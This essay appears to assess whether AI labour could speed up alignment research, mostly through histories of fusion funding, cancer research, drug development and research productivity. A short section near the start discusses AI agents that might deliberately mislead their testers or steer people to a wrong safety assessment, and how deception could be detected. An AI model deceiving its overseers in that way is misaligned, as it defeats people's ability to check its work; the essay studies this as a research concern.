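Conceptual research is work that people have to judge mainly by thinking and arguing, rather than by experiment or proof. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, where disagreements last and the record of agreed progress is much weaker. He also includes the parts of alignment that deal with untestable strategies, definitions of agency and the overall case that a system is safe. The category depends only on how people can judge the work, so he excludes relativity, a great conceptual advance that physicists could test.

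If he is right, AI labour should help most with tasks that can be scored, somewhat less with normal science and least with conceptual research. He says this is a guess. Models already seem to him better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments.

One reader of the essay objected that normal science is full of conceptual work too. The reader had found two measurements of how long brain cells take to reabsorb a chemical messenger, one of about 1 millisecond and the other of about 10. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both figures. The contradiction goes away when somebody realises that one team was measuring something else, such as how quickly the messenger leaves the gap between the cells.

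Carlsmith replied that once anyone, including an AI, suggests this, other people can probably test it. Developers could therefore train a model to make such suggestions. The reader objected that a person can usually check a mistake that an AI points out in a paper, but has nothing to check when the AI reports that the paper is missing nothing. This objection seems stronger than Carlsmith's reply, since a model can get every testable suggestion right and still overlook the one that matters. Carlsmith's best answer is that the same difficulty would hold back AI in biology and in capabilities research, so companies have a financial incentive to solve it.

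Their incentive may not fully extend to alignment. Another reader noted that a company can eventually judge capabilities research by revenue and try again after a failure, whereas people have to judge alignment by fallible opinion and may get only one attempt. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research could well be inherently easier to automate.

### Judging the work or the worker

A physicist can assess a textbook by following its derivations, which Carlsmith calls output-focused judgement, or by asking who wrote and reviewed it, which he calls process-focused judgement. Scientists normally use both. A manager who knows that an employee is honest needs to check the employee's code only for honest mistakes, and that check would probably miss a bug hidden on purpose.

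People know much less about the motives and habits of AI agents than about those of their human colleagues, so the same paper is weaker evidence if an agent wrote it. This may be the most important reason an hour of AI research could be worth less than an hour of human research of the same apparent quality. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even agents with no wish to deceive could lead people to a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment.

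AI can help people judge its output. It can split a long argument into steps small enough to check, or two copies can argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that this works at every level of difficulty. A large team of randomly chosen online workers probably could not assess new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, however many debates they heard. But at first people would have to judge only research of human quality, as in Leike's plan.

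To judge the process, researchers can study how a model behaves as it moves from work they can check to work they can't. They might train it on physics problems of difficulty 1, see whether it also does well at difficulty 2, and treat the result as evidence about difficulty 3. They can also look inside the model for signs of deception. The first method fails if the model is deliberately misleading its testers, so Carlsmith puts great weight on detecting and preventing such deception.

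### Using the testable work to reach the rest

Carlsmith is optimistic because he thinks researchers can test these methods of judgement by experiment. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can recover them with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and check whether readers who missed them at first find them with AI assistance. They could train a model only on text written before a certain date and score its forecasts of what happened next. Agents could run many such experiments, so a surplus of hours for empirical research might lead to better ways of judging conceptual research.

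This is the most promising reply to Wentworth, because it tries to provide the signal that he says alignment lacks. It depends on whether methods that work where someone knows the answer also work where nobody does. They may not, since a mistake that a researcher plants in an argument may be easier to find than one that the whole field shares. But Carlsmith notes that philosophers agree to a fair extent on what counts as a good argument, even when they disagree about the conclusion, so tests on narrow questions could be informative.

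Cotton-Barratt thinks that good automation of conceptual research would come close to meeting the whole challenge, because the system could then prepare the other kinds of work. For him, empirical and direct work has the more modest purpose of keeping systems safe enough to avoid a catastrophe in the meantime. Direct work could in principle produce a completely safe system, but without better concepts it would be hard to be confident that it had, and developers would be relying on luck again with each new generation of AI.

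The plan could also fail because alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work, which leaves developers little to train an automated alignment researcher on. Running more agents would not add experts who can give reliable feedback, and those experts' hours would stay scarce even if every other kind of labour became abundant. Carlsmith admitted that practical failures like these worry him more directly than the possibility that alignment research is too hard to automate.

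Time is the shortage most closely tied to AI labour. Cotton-Barratt sees little reason to hurry the automation of empirical alignment research, because companies will automate it anyway along with the rest of AI research. They may then be rapidly making AI more capable long before any AI can identify which alignment experiments are worth running.

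## What money and staff did for fusion and cancer

Neither cancer research nor fusion fits the claim that money bought little progress well, though the war on cancer is Wentworth's chief example and other sceptics cite fusion. American spending on magnetic fusion, the most developed approach, peaked in 1977 and then fell for most of the next two decades, so nobody knows whether the money its planners asked for would have produced a power station. Cancer research did get much more money, and the American death rate from cancer has fallen by a third since 1991, though most of that fall probably came from less smoking and earlier detection.

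### How physicists measure progress in fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Most reactor designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and heat them to more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature they form a plasma, a gas whose electrons have broken away from their atoms. No solid container could hold it, so the tokamak, the most common type of machine, uses magnetic fields to keep it in a doughnut-shaped ring. The main alternative is to crush a pellet of fuel with lasers so quickly that some of it fuses before it flies apart.

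Physicists compare these machines by their triple product, which is density times temperature times energy confinement time. The confinement time is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if the heating stopped.

Density, temperature and confinement time are multiplied together because a reactor has to make heat faster than it loses it. Nuclei fuse in pairs, so fusion power is proportional to the square of the density, n², times a reaction rate that depends on the temperature T. The heat stored in the plasma is proportional to nT and escapes over the confinement time τ, so the loss is proportional to nT/τ. Dividing power by loss gives nτ × (reaction rate)/T. Between about 10 and 20 keV (roughly 115 to 230 million degrees), the reaction rate grows roughly as T², so the ratio is roughly proportional to n × T × τ.

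John Lawson, a British engineer, worked out conditions of this kind in 1955, before any machine came near meeting them. Fusion researchers have therefore had an agreed measure with a known target ever since. Alignment researchers have no such target.

The triple product is still a proxy. Density and confinement time can make up for each other, but neither can make up for a low temperature. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives the example of MagLIF, an American experiment that recorded a higher triple product than any tokamak, but at only 2.6 keV, too cold for the result to mean what it would in a tokamak. In laser fusion, the triple product stops working as a measure once the fuel ignites. The best shots have lower triple products than some weaker ones because the burning fuel blows itself apart sooner. Physicists then use the gain, which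 is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel. A gain of 1 is called scientific breakeven.

A fusion power station needs more than high gain. In their earlier survey, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021), Wurzel and Hsu called the Lawson criterion only one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes commercially viable.

### Fast progress, then a plateau

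Plasmas proved much harder to hold than physicists had hoped in the 1950s, and for years nobody had a design that worked well. Congress gave the American fusion programme between about $120 million and $200 million a year from 1959 to 1972, in 2000 dollars, according to Rowberg's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000).

Fusion's breakthrough came in the late 1960s, when Soviet physicists in Moscow announced that their T-3 tokamak held heat far better than other machines. Many Western physicists doubted the claim until a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow in 1969 and confirmed the reported plasma temperature. Laboratories elsewhere then rushed to build tokamaks, and the American fusion budget rose more than sixfold between 1970 and 1977.

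T-3 had a triple product of 2.0 × 10¹⁶ keV seconds per cubic metre. By 1974, before most of the new American money arrived, a French tokamak had reached 65 times that. A machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached 2.4 × 10¹⁹ in 1978. In February 1995, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton held 6.6 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic metre at 43 keV with a confinement time of 0.28 seconds. The product of those three figures is 7.9 × 10²⁰, about 40,000 times the T-3 result.

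Over those 26 years the triple product doubled about every 20 months on average, but progress was already slowing while budgets were high. The record rose 1,200-fold in the nine years to 1978 and only 33-fold in the next seventeen.

No tokamak had beaten TFTR's triple product when Wurzel and Hsu updated their list in August 2025. That record makes progress look somewhat flatter than it was, because TFTR owed it to exceptionally hot nuclei, and the Joint European Torus (JET) in England achieved more than twice TFTR's gain in 1997 with a lower triple product. JET also produced record amounts of fusion energy, 59 megajoules (MJ) in 2021 and 69 MJ in 2023, in campaigns not designed to set records for gain. Still, 30 years is a long time for a field to go without beating its main record. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, should reach about nine times TFTR's triple product,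 but nobody has yet built a tokamak on that scale.

### The plan of 1976

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (July 1976) set out five levels of effort and when each might produce a demonstration reactor. The planners warned that a practical fusion system might never be built at the lowest level. A moderately growing programme would take until the early 21st century. An "aggressive" programme, which they worked out in most detail, would deliver a reactor in 1998 for about $15.5 billion in 1978 dollars. A programme that met every reasonable request at once might deliver one around 1990 for $20.1 billion.

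More money shortened the planned schedule for fusion, but only up to a point. Even in the fastest version, with first claim on staff, facilities and funds, the planners allowed about 14 years. The aggressive version took 22 years, with a test reactor built from 1979 to 1985, an experimental power reactor from 1985 to 1991, and the demonstration reactor from 1991 to 1998. Construction filled 19 of those years because each machine depended on results from the one before. The fastest version saved time by overlapping the stages, which meant committing to a machine before the previous one had been shown to work.

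Congress never funded the aggressive programme. The table compares the funding it required with what Congress appropriated, using Rowberg's figures converted to 1978 dollars at the price levels implied by his own table.

| Fiscal year | Needed for a reactor in 1998 ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 325 |
| 1982 | 755 | 322 |
| 1986 | 794 | 231 |
| 1990 | 746 | 173 |
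| 1995 | 1,041 | 168 |
| 1998 | 654 | 99 |

From 1978 to 1998 the programme received about $4.5 billion of the $15.5 billion. In 1980 Congress passed an act that called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort, but the government never carried it out. The oil shortages that had made fusion look urgent were ending, and the U.S. Department of Energy (1985) saw "less urgency" and had stopped using the year 2000 to set the programme's pace. Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third in 1996, had TFTR shut down in 1997 and withdrew the United States from ITER in 1998.

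Of the plan's $15.5 billion, about $9 billion was for operations, which included salaries and much else, and $6.5 billion was for construction and equipment. Congress provided $4.5 billion, which would not have covered construction and equipment even if every fusion researcher had worked for free.

### Was fusion starved of money?

Fusion's defenders conclude that the field was underfunded rather than stalled. In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, Dean (2004) plots the planned budgets against the actual ones. He argues that physicists would probably have achieved ignition, the point at which fusion reactions keep the fuel hot by themselves, in a magnetic machine by 2004 if the government had built the Compact Ignition Tokamak. An expert panel had expected that machine to be built in the early 1990s. Dean had chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan and was running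 an organisation that promotes fusion, so he was defending his own forecast. But he is right that nobody can hold the planners to a date that depended on money they didn't get.

A lack of money cannot explain the whole delay. TFTR's designers meant it to reach breakeven, but its best gain was 0.28, and its managers repeatedly postponed their demonstration of scientific feasibility. Rowberg notes that by 2000 the European and Japanese programmes were considerably larger than the American one, and they had not built a power station either. The later stages of the 1976 plan depended on earlier machines performing well, so they would probably have slipped even with full funding.

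Rowberg cites estimates that a first experiment with a new way of confining plasma costs less than $10 million, proof of principle up to $100 million, and a machine for developing fusion energy $500 million to $3 billion, plus $50 million to $300 million a year to run it. Each success therefore makes the next test harder to fund. More researchers could have produced more ideas for the early experiments, but Congress would still have had to choose one or two for the most expensive stage. Congress worried about choosing too early, as the programme had arguably done when it concentrated on the tokamak in the 1980s.

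The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, better shows what happens when the money does arrive. Its budget came from the nuclear weapons programme, which was much better funded than magnetic fusion. In 2004, Dean reported that the facility aimed to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. Construction ran from 1997 to 2009, but a shot in 2013 produced 0.014 MJ from 1.8 MJ of laser energy. A shot in August 2021 produced 1.3 MJ, and one on 5 December 2022 produced 3.15 MJ from 2.05 MJ, making it the first controlled fusion experiment to pass breakeven.

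Gains in later shots varied between 1.3 and 2.4 until April 2025, when a shot released 8.6 MJ from 2.1 MJ of laser light, a gain of 4.13. The lasers draw about 300 MJ from the grid, so even that shot released energy equal to about 3 per cent of the electricity it used.

Between 2013 and 2025 the energy released rose about 600-fold, while the laser energy barely changed. Researchers did this by learning how to shape the fuel capsules and the laser pulses. Their understanding of the target limited progress in those years, so good AI labour might have sped it up. AI would still have had to wait for the shots that tested each design, and it could have done much less to shorten the 12 years of construction.

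ITER has taken longer to build than the 1976 planners would have believed. Its partners agreed to build it in 2006 and aimed for a first plasma in 2016. Its managers have since had to repair defective parts and revise the schedule several times, and they now expect to run it on deuterium and tritium in 2039. Most of the delay comes from making and assembling parts of unprecedented size, and hiring more physicists would not remove it.

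Private companies are trying to shorten this stage. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, plans to start its SPARC tokamak in 2027. SPARC is much smaller than ITER, but its projected triple product is nearly as high. The company can attempt this because SPARC's magnets use superconductors that physicists discovered only in the late 1980s. If SPARC works, a new material will have shortened the wait more than a larger staff would have, though people still had to turn the material into magnets. Helion, another American company, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Wurzel and Hsu's tables of published results include none from Helion. The best figures they list for two other private companies, Tokamak Energy and Zap Energy, are about 1/125 and 1/650 of TFTR's.

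So far, AI has mainly helped fusion researchers run and simulate existing machines. In 2022 researchers at the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller by trial and error in a simulator, then used it to hold plasmas in several shapes in a real tokamak in Lausanne. Two years later a Princeton-led team used a model that predicted a common kind of plasma instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to steer the plasma away from it. Physicists also train neural networks to imitate slow simulations of turbulence, which lets them compare many more designs before building one. These uses get more out of each machine and may prevent some expensive mistakes, but they haven't yet produced a machine that people could not have built without AI.

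### A moon landing without the physics

In his January 1971 State of the Union message, President Richard Nixon asked Congress for $100 million for cancer research and called for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken people to the moon. According to The Cancer Letter, he also promised to request whatever more could be used well. He signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December.

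The people closest to the effort were more careful. Two weeks before the signing, Benno Schmidt, an attorney who had chaired the Senate's expert panel on cancer, gave a speech calling for the best possible programme "without arousing false hopes or false expectations". The Cancer Letter's *Cancer reflects on progress* (2021) reprints the speech. Newsweek's *The War Against Cancer* (1971) reported that no cure was in sight, although it credited recent discoveries with lifting research to a new level. Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, compared the effort to "trying to land a man on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity", according to a later article on the history site Bunk.

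Craig Thompson, then head of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York, made the same point in the centre's *Mission Possible?*. He said NASA had all the physics it needed when it planned the Apollo missions, whereas biologists still didn't understand enough about cancer to engineer a solution. In 1971 they didn't know that normal human cells carry genes that can turn them cancerous.

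Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop discovered the first of those genes within ten years of the act, when they found that a virus that causes tumours in chickens had picked up its cancer gene from ordinary cells. Thompson thinks nobody would have predicted this in 1971, and he prefers to see the act as an investment that paid off over time. He led an institution that depends on such money, but the discovery weakens the claim that spending before the concepts exist is wasted. Part of the money paid for people to look for the concepts, including in areas that a plan to cure cancer would probably have left out.

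### What happened to the death rate

The National Cancer Institute's budget grew from about $230 million in 1971 to about $7.2 billion in 2024, roughly a fourfold increase after inflation. Statisticians judge the results by the age-adjusted death rate, because cancer is mainly a disease of older people and the population has aged. This rate is the number of people in every 100,000 who would have died of cancer if the country had always had the mix of ages it had in 2000, the standard that OncLive (2026) describes.

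On that measure the death rate rose for two decades after the act, from about 199 per 100,000 in 1975 to about 215 in 1991. The American Cancer Society (2026) reports that it then fell 34 per cent by 2023, which brings it to about 142. The drop since 1975 is a little under 30 per cent. The society estimates that the decline since 1991 has averted 4.8 million deaths, but it expects about 626,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2026, and the incidence of several common cancers is rising.

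The 34 per cent fall averages 1.3 per cent a year, less than the 2 per cent that Amodei cited. Reducing the death rate by 95 per cent at the slower pace would take about 230 years.

Two well-known assessments came out before the fall in cancer death rates was obvious. John Bailar, a biostatistician who had edited the National Cancer Institute's journal, wrote with Elaine Smith in 1986 that 35 years of effort focused largely on treatment had been a "qualified failure". In 1997 he and Heather Gornik found that the age-adjusted death rate was 6 per cent higher in 1994 than in 1970, and argued for shifting money towards prevention. Their numbers were sound. The rate had begun to fall in 1991, but by 1994 it had dropped only about 1 per cent, too little to distinguish from a plateau with much confidence.

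The delay makes the death rate hard to use as a measure of research. Lung cancer usually appears decades after people start smoking, so the death rate in 1986 depended heavily on how many people had smoked in the 1950s and 1960s. It was of almost no use for judging whether the laboratories of 1986 were doing good work or which projects deserved money.

### How much of the decline came from research

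*Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes the decline largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, but does not estimate how much each contributed. In 2024, modellers at the National Cancer Institute made such estimates for five cancers: lung, breast, bowel, prostate and cervical. They estimated that the United States averted 5.9 million deaths from these cancers between 1975 and 2020, 80 per cent of them through prevention and screening. Less smoking alone prevented about 3.4 million deaths. Treatment accounted for the other 20 per cent, though its share was about three-quarters for breast cancer.

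The estimate probably understates the effect of treatment, because it leaves out blood cancers, childhood cancers and melanoma, where drugs have made some of the largest differences. It also depends on a model's estimate of how many people would have died if nobody had quit smoking. But the smoking figure is so large that no plausible correction would make treatment the main cause.

British and American researchers had shown by 1950 that smokers were far more likely to get lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General accepted in 1964 that smoking caused it. Another generation passed before the overall cancer death rate began to fall. Addiction, tobacco companies and slow legislation delayed the decline, and thousands more cancer biologists could have done little about them. The largest saving of life in the war on cancer came mostly from acting on the 1950 finding, which was already 21 years old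 when Nixon made his speech.

Treatment looks more successful when judged by survival rates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that seven in ten American cancer patients now live at least five years after diagnosis, up from half in the mid-1970s, and quotes Rebecca Siegel of the American Cancer Society, who attributes the rise largely to decades of research. But earlier detection raises the survival rate even when it saves nobody. A man who dies of cancer at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if doctors found the tumour at 64, but not if they found it at 66.

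Figures for patients whose cancer has already spread are less affected by this problem, though better scans can distort them too. Click2Houston (2026) reports that these patients' five-year survival has risen from 17 to 35 per cent. For lung cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body, it is still only 10 per cent. Treatment has clearly improved, but it still needs to improve a lot for some of the most common deadly cancers.

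For the cancer drug imatinib, the research before clinical trials took far longer than the trials. In 1960, two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormal chromosome in patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. In 1973, Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had swapped pieces, and during the 1980s other laboratories worked out that the swap creates an overactive enzyme. Doctors first gave patients imatinib, which blocks the enzyme, in 1998, after 38 years spent understanding the disease and finding the drug. American regulators approved it in 2001. The trials took less than three years because the drug worked so well that its effect was clear without many patients or a long follow-up.

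Few cancers have such a simple cause, and most new drugs help only a little. A trial has to be large and long to detect a small benefit. A trial that takes three years to enrol its patients and follows each one for five lasts eight years. If a second trial of the same length has to wait for the result, the two take sixteen years. AI-designed drugs would have to pass the same trials, though better biology shortens trials by producing drugs with effects large enough to notice early.

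### Which shortage came when

Fusion physicists lacked a workable concept until the tokamak, and it is not obvious that any American budget in the 1960s would have produced one sooner. For a few years afterwards, fairly cheap machines were enough and progress was very fast. Then each step needed a machine that cost more and took longer to build. From the 1980s, the American programme lacked the money for those machines. ITER's builders have had much of the money but have struggled with construction. At NIF, a lack of understanding again held back progress after 2009.

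Cancer researchers did not understand the basic biology of the disease in 1971 or for years afterwards. Once they understood some of it, new drugs could reach patients no faster than doctors could enrol people in trials and follow them. Prevention depended throughout on whether people would act on what researchers already knew.

The people who ran the fusion programme knew better what they were missing than those who ran the cancer programme. In 1976, fusion planners could list 21 requirements for a demonstration reactor, covering topics from the behaviour of burning plasma to the handling of tritium, and the kinds of tests that would settle each. They underestimated the difficulty, but a larger workforce would have known where to start. Spiegelman complained that nobody in 1971 could have written such a list for cancer.

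Alignment researchers could write one for the failures that benchmarks already measure. For systems more capable than people, their position is closer to that of the cancer researchers, though their experiments are much faster. A large AI workforce could therefore try many more ideas, but it would still need an unexpected one, like studying chicken viruses to understand cancer.

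## What more researchers have bought in other fields

Economists who have measured the effect of adding researchers across whole industries usually find that progress increases, but much less than proportionally.

### More researchers for the same progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of whatever a field tries to improve, divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, so a pay rise doesn't count as extra research.

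Their best-known example is the computer chip. Chip makers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so research productivity has fallen to about one-eighteenth of what it was. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

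The decline in research productivity looks steep partly because growth is counted in percentages. A chip in 1971 had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling it added 2,300. Doubling a chip with ten billion adds ten billion, and each researcher now adds far more transistors than in 1971. Alignment has no agreed measure of progress, in either percentages or absolute amounts, so nobody can say whether its research productivity is rising or falling.

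The chip figures give a rough idea of what a sudden increase in researchers could achieve. The industry went through about 21 doublings while its research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. If the industry had suddenly acquired ten times as many researchers and then stopped hiring, the next doubling would have taken about ten weeks instead of two years. Each later doubling would have been harder, and after 17 the pace would have been back to about one every two years. Those 17 doublings would have taken about 12 years instead of 34. This estimate assumes that ten times as many researchers work ten times as fast, which is generous because the industry also has to build factories.

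Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that growth has slowed because ideas are harder to find. They followed American firms over four decades and found that patents per unit of research spending are rising. Firms that patent more still raise output per worker faster, but after allowing for patents, the average firm grows more slowly than it once did.

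*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, applies this dispute to AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right, the obvious remedy is more and better researchers, which AI could supply. If Fort and colleagues are right, firms have plenty of ideas and something else holds back their growth. The rise in patents doesn't settle the matter, because firms may be filing more of them for smaller inventions. Still, something similar to what Fort and colleagues describe could plausibly happen in alignment, with a company's agents finding many good safety techniques that its product teams never adopt.

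### Cheaper tools and dearer drugs

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold, halving about every nine years. Scannell reviews the causes in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. He and his colleagues had named the trend in 2012 by spelling Moore backwards, because the tools of drug research were improving as fast as chips while new drugs got more expensive to develop. Reading DNA, for example, became cheaper by many orders of magnitude.

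The number of drugs approved each year stayed between 20 and 30 while spending grew, and it has roughly doubled since 2010. The number approved per dollar has therefore recovered a small part of its earlier fall. Companies have also turned to rare diseases, so fewer patients could take each new drug.

Scannell blames two linked causes. Old drugs become cheap when their patents expire but work just as well, so a new drug for the same disease has to beat a good, cheap one. Companies therefore move to diseases that earlier research failed to treat, which tend to be those for which laboratory tests poorly predict what will happen in patients. Animal tests for bacterial infections predicted well, and researchers used them to find excellent antibiotics, which left little commercial reason to keep using the tests. Researchers still rely on the poorly predictive tests for advanced cancers and Alzheimer's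 disease.

He thinks that a more accurate test is usually worth more than being able to test hundreds of times as many candidates. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the true quality of drug candidates follows a bell curve, and a laboratory test correlates with it at 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 a random one. If researchers test 100 candidates and choose the top scorer, its true quality will average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean. If they test 10,000, it will average about 1.5. They could do almost as well with 100 candidates and a test that correlates at 0.6.

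Companies still spend more on candidate drugs than on tests. They can patent a new chemical, but once a trial has shown that a mechanism works in patients, rivals can exploit it without paying for the test that led to it. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on laboratory models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. He expected AI to help mainly with chemistry, which was already the easy part. He wrote before AI agents could run experiments, but better agents alone would not make a bad test predictive.

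### A budget that doubled in five years

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion. When Congress was considering a similar increase for physics and related fields, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen studied the results of the NIH doubling. They concluded in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) that rapid increases work much less well than steady ones, according to a summary by SSTI, an American science policy nonprofit.

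*Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the same case. The extra money didn't appear to produce a large increase in high-quality research, and it made some existing problems worse, especially for younger scientists. Universities had hired many of them during the boom, and when the budget stopped growing, they competed for grants with everyone else who had joined. NIH funded about 30 per cent of applications in 2003 but only about 20 per cent by 2006.

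Suppose an agency has 400 four-year grants running, with 100 ending and 100 beginning each year. If its budget doubles over four years, it can start 200 new grants every year from the first increase onward. If the budget doubles over two years, it can start 300 in each of those years but only 100 in each of the next two, because the only money freed up then comes from the 100 old grants ending each year. Scientists hired during the increase would be applying when the agency is starting a third as many grants. The agency spends more in total on the faster schedule, but it builds up a workforce that it then cannot support.

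The economist Austan Goolsbee identified a different loss in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending pays salaries, and the number of scientists can't grow quickly, so extra government money partly raises the pay of people who would have done research anyway. He found significant rises in survey data on wages, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was close to defence. He calculated that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. At the upper end, an estimate of 15 extra hours of research should have been ten.

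In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2000), Paul Romer blamed the universities' slow response. He argued that the United States had subsidised companies' demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would train more of them.

The best evidence that extra money buys results comes from variation in NIH funding. NIH's rules for reviewing applications sometimes give one research area more money than another for reasons unrelated to its promise. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) used those differences to estimate how many private patents the extra money produced, and found 2.3 for every $10 million. An earlier version of the study found 3.1, according to NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), so the size of the effect depends on the method, but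 both versions found that more money led to more patents. The study doesn't contradict the findings on the doubling, since the money it traced went to a field that had the staff to use it.

### Fields too large to read

Extra papers can also change how a field treats new ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In subjects that publish many papers a year, new work mostly cites papers that are already highly cited, and the list of most-cited papers hardly changes. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of the field's citations, and when it published about 100,000 a year, they received 16.7 per cent.

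Chu and Evans suspect that readers who can't keep up judge a new paper by how it relates to work they already know. A paper that fits nothing familiar is then hard to get published, read or cited. Chu and Evans concede in a supplement to *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a field's age, rather than its size, could explain the pattern. A young field may try many directions until it finds a fruitful one, which then attracts both citations and researchers.

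Whichever explanation is right, alignment has so far been almost unaffected. If each of the roughly 600 people who work full-time on catastrophic risks from AI wrote two papers a year, they would produce 1,200. A hundredfold increase would bring that to 120,000, about the higher of those two figures for electrical engineering.

### Surges that worked

The Apollo programme, the Human Genome Project, the drugs against HIV and the COVID-19 vaccines are among the best-known efforts that received a great deal of money and staff in a few years and did what they had promised. Like the famous failures, they can't be used to estimate a base rate, but they show the conditions under which a surge of money and staff can work, especially when compared with a similar effort that failed.

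The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak and cost about $26 billion. It put two men on the moon in July 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. The theory of rockets was more than half a century old, but nobody could adequately explain why the flames in the Saturn V rocket's engines sometimes began to oscillate violently enough to destroy an engine. Engineers fired full-size engines about 2,000 times, set off small bombs inside them to disturb the flame, and changed the design until the flame settled by itself. They could make up for the missing theory with labour because each firing showed clearly, within seconds, whether the design worked.

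The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. It finished two years early and under budget, although the last 8 per cent of the genome was not sequenced until 2022. Frederick Sanger had developed the underlying method by 1977, so the remaining work was mostly to make it faster and cheaper. Anyone could measure progress by counting the letters and checking the error rate against a target of one mistake in 10,000. The project met its sequencing goals, but many people had supported it in the hope of new medicines. Those came much more slowly, and the cost of developing a new drug kept rising over the same decades.

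French researchers isolated HIV in 1983. The first drug, AZT, reached patients in 1987, partly because a chemist had already made it in 1964 in a failed attempt to treat cancer. The virus soon became resistant to any single drug. Researchers learned to count the copies of the virus in a patient's blood, so they could tell within weeks whether a treatment worked, and by 1996 doctors were combining three drugs. The American death rate from HIV fell by 47 per cent the next year. Scannell recalls that some commentators saw this as the return of a golden age in drug research.

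Volunteers received the first experimental COVID-19 vaccine about nine weeks after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Work on related viruses had already shown which protein to target and how to keep it in the right shape, and researchers had spent 15 years improving the technique behind the fastest vaccines, which carry genetic instructions into cells. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Because the virus was spreading fast, the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial needed only a few months to record 170 cases among about 43,000 volunteers. Of those cases, 162 were in people who had received the placebo.

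In each of these efforts, someone had shown that the central step was possible before most of the money arrived. The teams could also measure how close they were to the goal, and their tests were quick or cheap compared with the budget. Fusion researchers had a good measure too, but after the 1970s each new test needed a machine that took years to build.

The search for an HIV vaccine shows how much these conditions matter. In 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than 40 years later, regulators still haven't approved one, even though many of the institutions that paid for HIV drug research also paid for vaccine research. Almost nobody's immune system clears HIV unaided, so vaccine researchers had no example of success to copy. They also had no laboratory measurement that reliably predicted protection,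 so they had to give a vaccine to thousands of people and wait years to find out whether it worked.

Alignment has both kinds of problem. Extra labour should help with the failures that benchmarks already measure, but it may help as little with a system that might be hiding its aims as it did with the HIV vaccine.

### Which causes of weak returns apply to AI labour

Rising wages are probably the smallest worry, because AI agents draw no salary. But if computing power becomes as expensive as Patel expects, much of the extra money would go to higher computing prices, just as defence money went to higher pay for physicists. The pay of people who can judge alignment research may well rise too, because their number can't grow quickly.

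With AI agents, the delay while recruits train almost disappears. A company can also stop its agents without ruining anyone's career, so a boom in agents would not strand a generation of young scientists as the doubling of the NIH budget did. The people who direct the agents still take years to train, and they may have fewer chances to learn. Hao, Xu and colleagues found in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026) that natural science teams whose papers used AI had 1.99 junior scientists on average, compared with 2.89 on other teams. The difference in senior scientists was much smaller. A laboratory that replaces its junior scientists with agents saves money now but may lack people with the experience to judge research ten years later.

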